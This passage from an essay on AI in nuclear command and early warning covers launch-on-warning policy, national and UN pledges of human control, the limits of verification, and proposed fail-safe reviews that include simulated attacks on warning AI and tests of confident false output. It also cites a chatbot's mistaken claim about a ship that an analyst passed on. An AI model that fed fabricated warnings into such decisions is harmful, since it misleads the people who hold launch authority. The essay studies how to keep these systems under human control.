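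Getting leaders to accept such a rule is a harder problem, because the person whose power it would limit usually has to agree to it. The US president can currently order a launch alone. Torges argues that commanders have good reason to support protection against hackers, which preserves their control, but that they often resist checks on their own orders.

### Gaining time

**Forces that survive an attack.** A government with submarines that an enemy can't find gains much less by launching early. Such forces cost a lot and take years to build, and it is harder to get an order to a submarine at sea than to a silo. AI could also make these forces less secure. Kimball warns that using AI to find and track nuclear forces could make states doubt their ability to retaliate and tempt them to strike first in a crisis. A navy's tracking software could therefore increase the pressure to act on a doubtful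 warning, even if it isn't connected to the warning system.

**An end to launch on warning.** Kimball also wants nuclear states to give up policies of prompt retaliation. A leader who kept this commitment could not start a war over a false report of incoming missiles. The objection is that an attacker could then expect to destroy the other side's missiles in their silos, a risk that a country without missile submarines could hardly accept.

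A president could abandon the commitment in a moment, so an enemy might not believe it. It can still prevent accidents if it changes what the country's own leaders and officers plan and practise. A government could go further by storing warheads away from its missiles, so that a launch would take hours or days. This would be much harder to reverse on impulse than a commitment. In a crisis, though, each side might rush to put its warheads back first, and the other could take that as preparation for an attack.

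The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline between their leaders in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. In 1971 they agreed to tell each other immediately if their warning systems detected unidentified objects that could create a risk of nuclear war.

Asking a rival whether it has attacked requires little besides time, but the answer may not be very useful. A leader would deny a surprise attack whether or not they had launched one, so a denial barely changes the odds that an attack is under way. A claim that the recipient can check is far more useful. In 1995, a Norwegian official could have told Russia that the rocket was heading for Spitsbergen, and Russian radars could have confirmed it as they tracked the flight. The call would still have had to reach someone with authority within a few minutes.

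A further obstacle to such conversations, in Hayes's view, is that the two sides would lack a common vocabulary for early warning. Strategic Command's specialised terms are unknown to its adversaries and, to some extent, even to its allies. Hayes urges nuclear states to share their procedures with one another. But sharing them in detail could also show an enemy how to fool the system.

### What governments have promised

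Several governments have promised since 2022 to keep people in control of nuclear weapons. Kimball's speech quotes most of the national statements. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* quotes the main phrase of section 1638, a statement of policy in the US defence act for 2025. The broadest text is the UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). The table compares the wording of these commitments.

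| Text | What people must control | Does it reach AI in early warning? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US, British and French paper, 2022 | "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Probably, because of "informing" |
| Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, November 2024 | "the decision to use nuclear weapons" | No |
| Section 1638, US defence act for 2025 | The "execution of decisions by the President" | No |
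| UN General Assembly, December 2025 | All nuclear command, control and communications systems | Yes, if these include warning systems |
| Russian report on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, May 2026 | Human judgment must "play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" | Unclear |
| US report on the same treaty, 2026 | "informing and executing the President's decisions" to begin or end nuclear use | Probably, because of "informing" |

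The narrower promises do not protect against a president believing a false warning. Section 1638 seeks to protect the principle that people must take positive action to carry out the president's decisions. If an AI wrongly convinced a president that missiles were coming and human crews carried out the resulting order, they would still have followed that principle. What Biden and Xi affirmed would not rule this out either, since a human would have made the decision.

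The word "informing" covers more, but it is vague. An officer who reads an AI's assessment and forwards it to the president could count as a human in control of that step, and so could the analyst who forwarded the chatbot's mistaken claim about the Chinese ship. The promise would have to specify what the officer must check to be useful against false warnings, and none of the quoted passages does this.

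The 2026 American report has another gap because it mentions decisions to "initiate or terminate" nuclear use but not the decisions in between, such as what to hit next. That omission would allow the delegation that McGuire, the former State Department official, expects after the first nuclear strike.

These omissions matter more as armed forces use more AI. According to Kimball, Correll told a House committee in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to Strategic Command's work and helped it interpret "vast data streams". The quoted passage does not show whether those streams include missile warnings.

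A 2023 State Department draft of a declaration on military AI repeated the 2022 promise almost word for word, but Kimball reports that the published version omitted it. He adds that efforts to promote the declaration's principles stalled under the second Trump administration.

Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati, Malta and Mexico, none of which has nuclear weapons, first proposed the UN General Assembly resolution. In it, the Assembly "demands" human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. It also urges nuclear states to publish policies confirming that such systems will not start decisions on nuclear use by themselves. The resolution's preamble lists several of the dangers that the narrower promises leave out, including misleading outputs, automation bias and shorter times for responding. But the resolution does not bind states, and it asks them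 to report on their measures only voluntarily and without prejudice to national security.

The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. According to the United Nations, the votes against came from Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, but not from China.

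Britain, France and the United States opposed the resolution even though it cites their own promises of human control. One possible reason is that they had promised control over actions critical to a decision, while the Assembly demanded it over entire command systems. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* connects the American vote with Donald Trump's aim of winning a race for dominance in AI. At the same session, the US delegation objected that a companion resolution on military AI was a step towards "a global governance regime".

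Russia's vote is also hard to reconcile with its report of May 2026, in which it called the decisive role of human judgment "an immutable constant". The nuclear powers mostly seem willing to state the principle in their own words but unwilling to let other countries define it or ask how they apply it. China affirmed the principle when Xi met Biden in 2024, but only for the decision to use nuclear weapons.

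Diplomats made little progress on AI and nuclear weapons in 2026. The review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main agreement limiting the spread of nuclear weapons, ended without consensus for the third time in a row. According to the Arms Control Association's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026), the conference failed to address the connection between AI and nuclear weapons. The UN General Assembly had put the subject on the agenda of its 2026 session.

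On 4 December 2026, the 75 countries committed to the UN treaty banning nuclear weapons called on every nuclear-armed state to keep its weapons under human control. All nine nuclear-armed countries boycotted the conference, according to *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use* (Lederer, 2026), so the appeal came only from states with no nuclear launch systems to change.

### Whether anyone could check

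No outsider could currently verify any of these promises. A satellite can photograph a missile silo, but it can't show whether a person or a program would decide to launch after a warning. An inspector could examine the software, but the government could replace it the next day or switch to an automatic mode within moments. A physical gap between the warning computers and the launch equipment would be easier to inspect, but a government would have to let foreigners into some of its most secret buildings.

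The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *E-newsletter of the European Network of Independent Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Think Tanks* (2026) summarises a survey by Lora Saalman of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. Saalman found that China and India have released little official information about their nuclear command systems, while the United States has published a great deal. This makes it easier to compare promises with plans for the United States than for China or India, although the published plans may be out of date or incomplete.

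Kimball proposes that nuclear states regularly tell a standing group of government experts which AI tools they use in nuclear command and what precautions they take. The experts could not verify these reports, but they could ask follow-up questions and notice when a government's account changed. To write its reports, each government would also have to decide what its safeguards were.

A promise not to automate nuclear retaliation may be useful even if nobody can check it. Governments have their own reasons to avoid an accidental nuclear war, so they have less to gain from secretly breaking this promise than from hiding extra missiles. The main exception is a government that fears a first strike could kill its leaders, because it might see automated retaliation as its only way to deter an attack. Its rivals would have the most reason to want verification, but it would probably be the least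 willing to allow any.

### Fail-safe reviews and risk assessments

A government can look for faults in its own systems without waiting for a treaty. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) calls on every nuclear-armed country to carry out *fail-safe reviews*. These are regular, independent examinations of how well nuclear and related systems are protected against accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use.

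AI makes these reviews harder. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington research and advocacy group, says earlier reviews could assume that systems behaved largely as designed, that engineers could test them adequately, and that human judgment was central to decisions. All three assumptions may fail once AI shapes what people know about a crisis. The group adds that people who build advanced AI generally don't understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators don't understand advanced AI. A review team would presumably need both kinds of expert.

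The Federation of American Scientists' memo has a more specific plan for the United States. Its proposed risk assessment would apply stricter oversight to AI in early warning than to, say, a model of how warheads age. It would include three kinds of test:

- **Tests of false output.** Evaluators would measure how often a model confidently makes things up, using data like those it would handle in service. Some of these data would be secret, so public benchmarks would not be enough.
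- **Tests with operators.** People would use the system while tired, distracted or under pressure, so that evaluators could see whether they still noticed its mistakes.
- **Simulated attacks.** A team would try a range of known attacks on the AI and watch how both the software and its operators reacted.

The operator tests are the most valuable addition, because a model's accuracy in a laboratory doesn't show how an exhausted officer will act on its answer at night. They would also be the hardest to make realistic, since officers who know they are being tested may be more suspicious than usual. Testing against known attacks is a useful minimum, but an enemy would prefer to use one that nobody had seen.

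Reviewers could add tests based on past false alarms. On an isolated copy of the system, they could make exercise data appear on the display as a real attack, as happened in 1979, or change zeros to 2s in outgoing messages, as the faulty chip apparently did in 1980. They could time how long the AI and the crew took to notice the error, and check whether a cancellation reached everyone who had received the false report. These tests could find weak procedures that a government could fix within weeks, but they couldn't show that new faults were rare enough to justify automatic retaliation. That would take far more trials than anyone could run.

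The memo and the Nuclear Threat Initiative differ on how independent the assessors should be. Under the memo's plan, Strategic Command and the Pentagon's AI office would run the assessments, with advice from other agencies. Strategic Command knows the warning system best, but it might be reluctant to reject an AI tool it had spent years asking for. Independent reviewers would have less reason to approve the software, but they would need access to secrets that commanders may not want to share.

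If engineers updated a warning model every month and reviewers returned every few years, the reviewers would examine only a small fraction of the versions that crews relied on. Any update that could change how the system classified an attack would need its own tests before it went live. A government that found this too slow could keep the older software in the warning system and run the new model alongside it without letting it send alerts.
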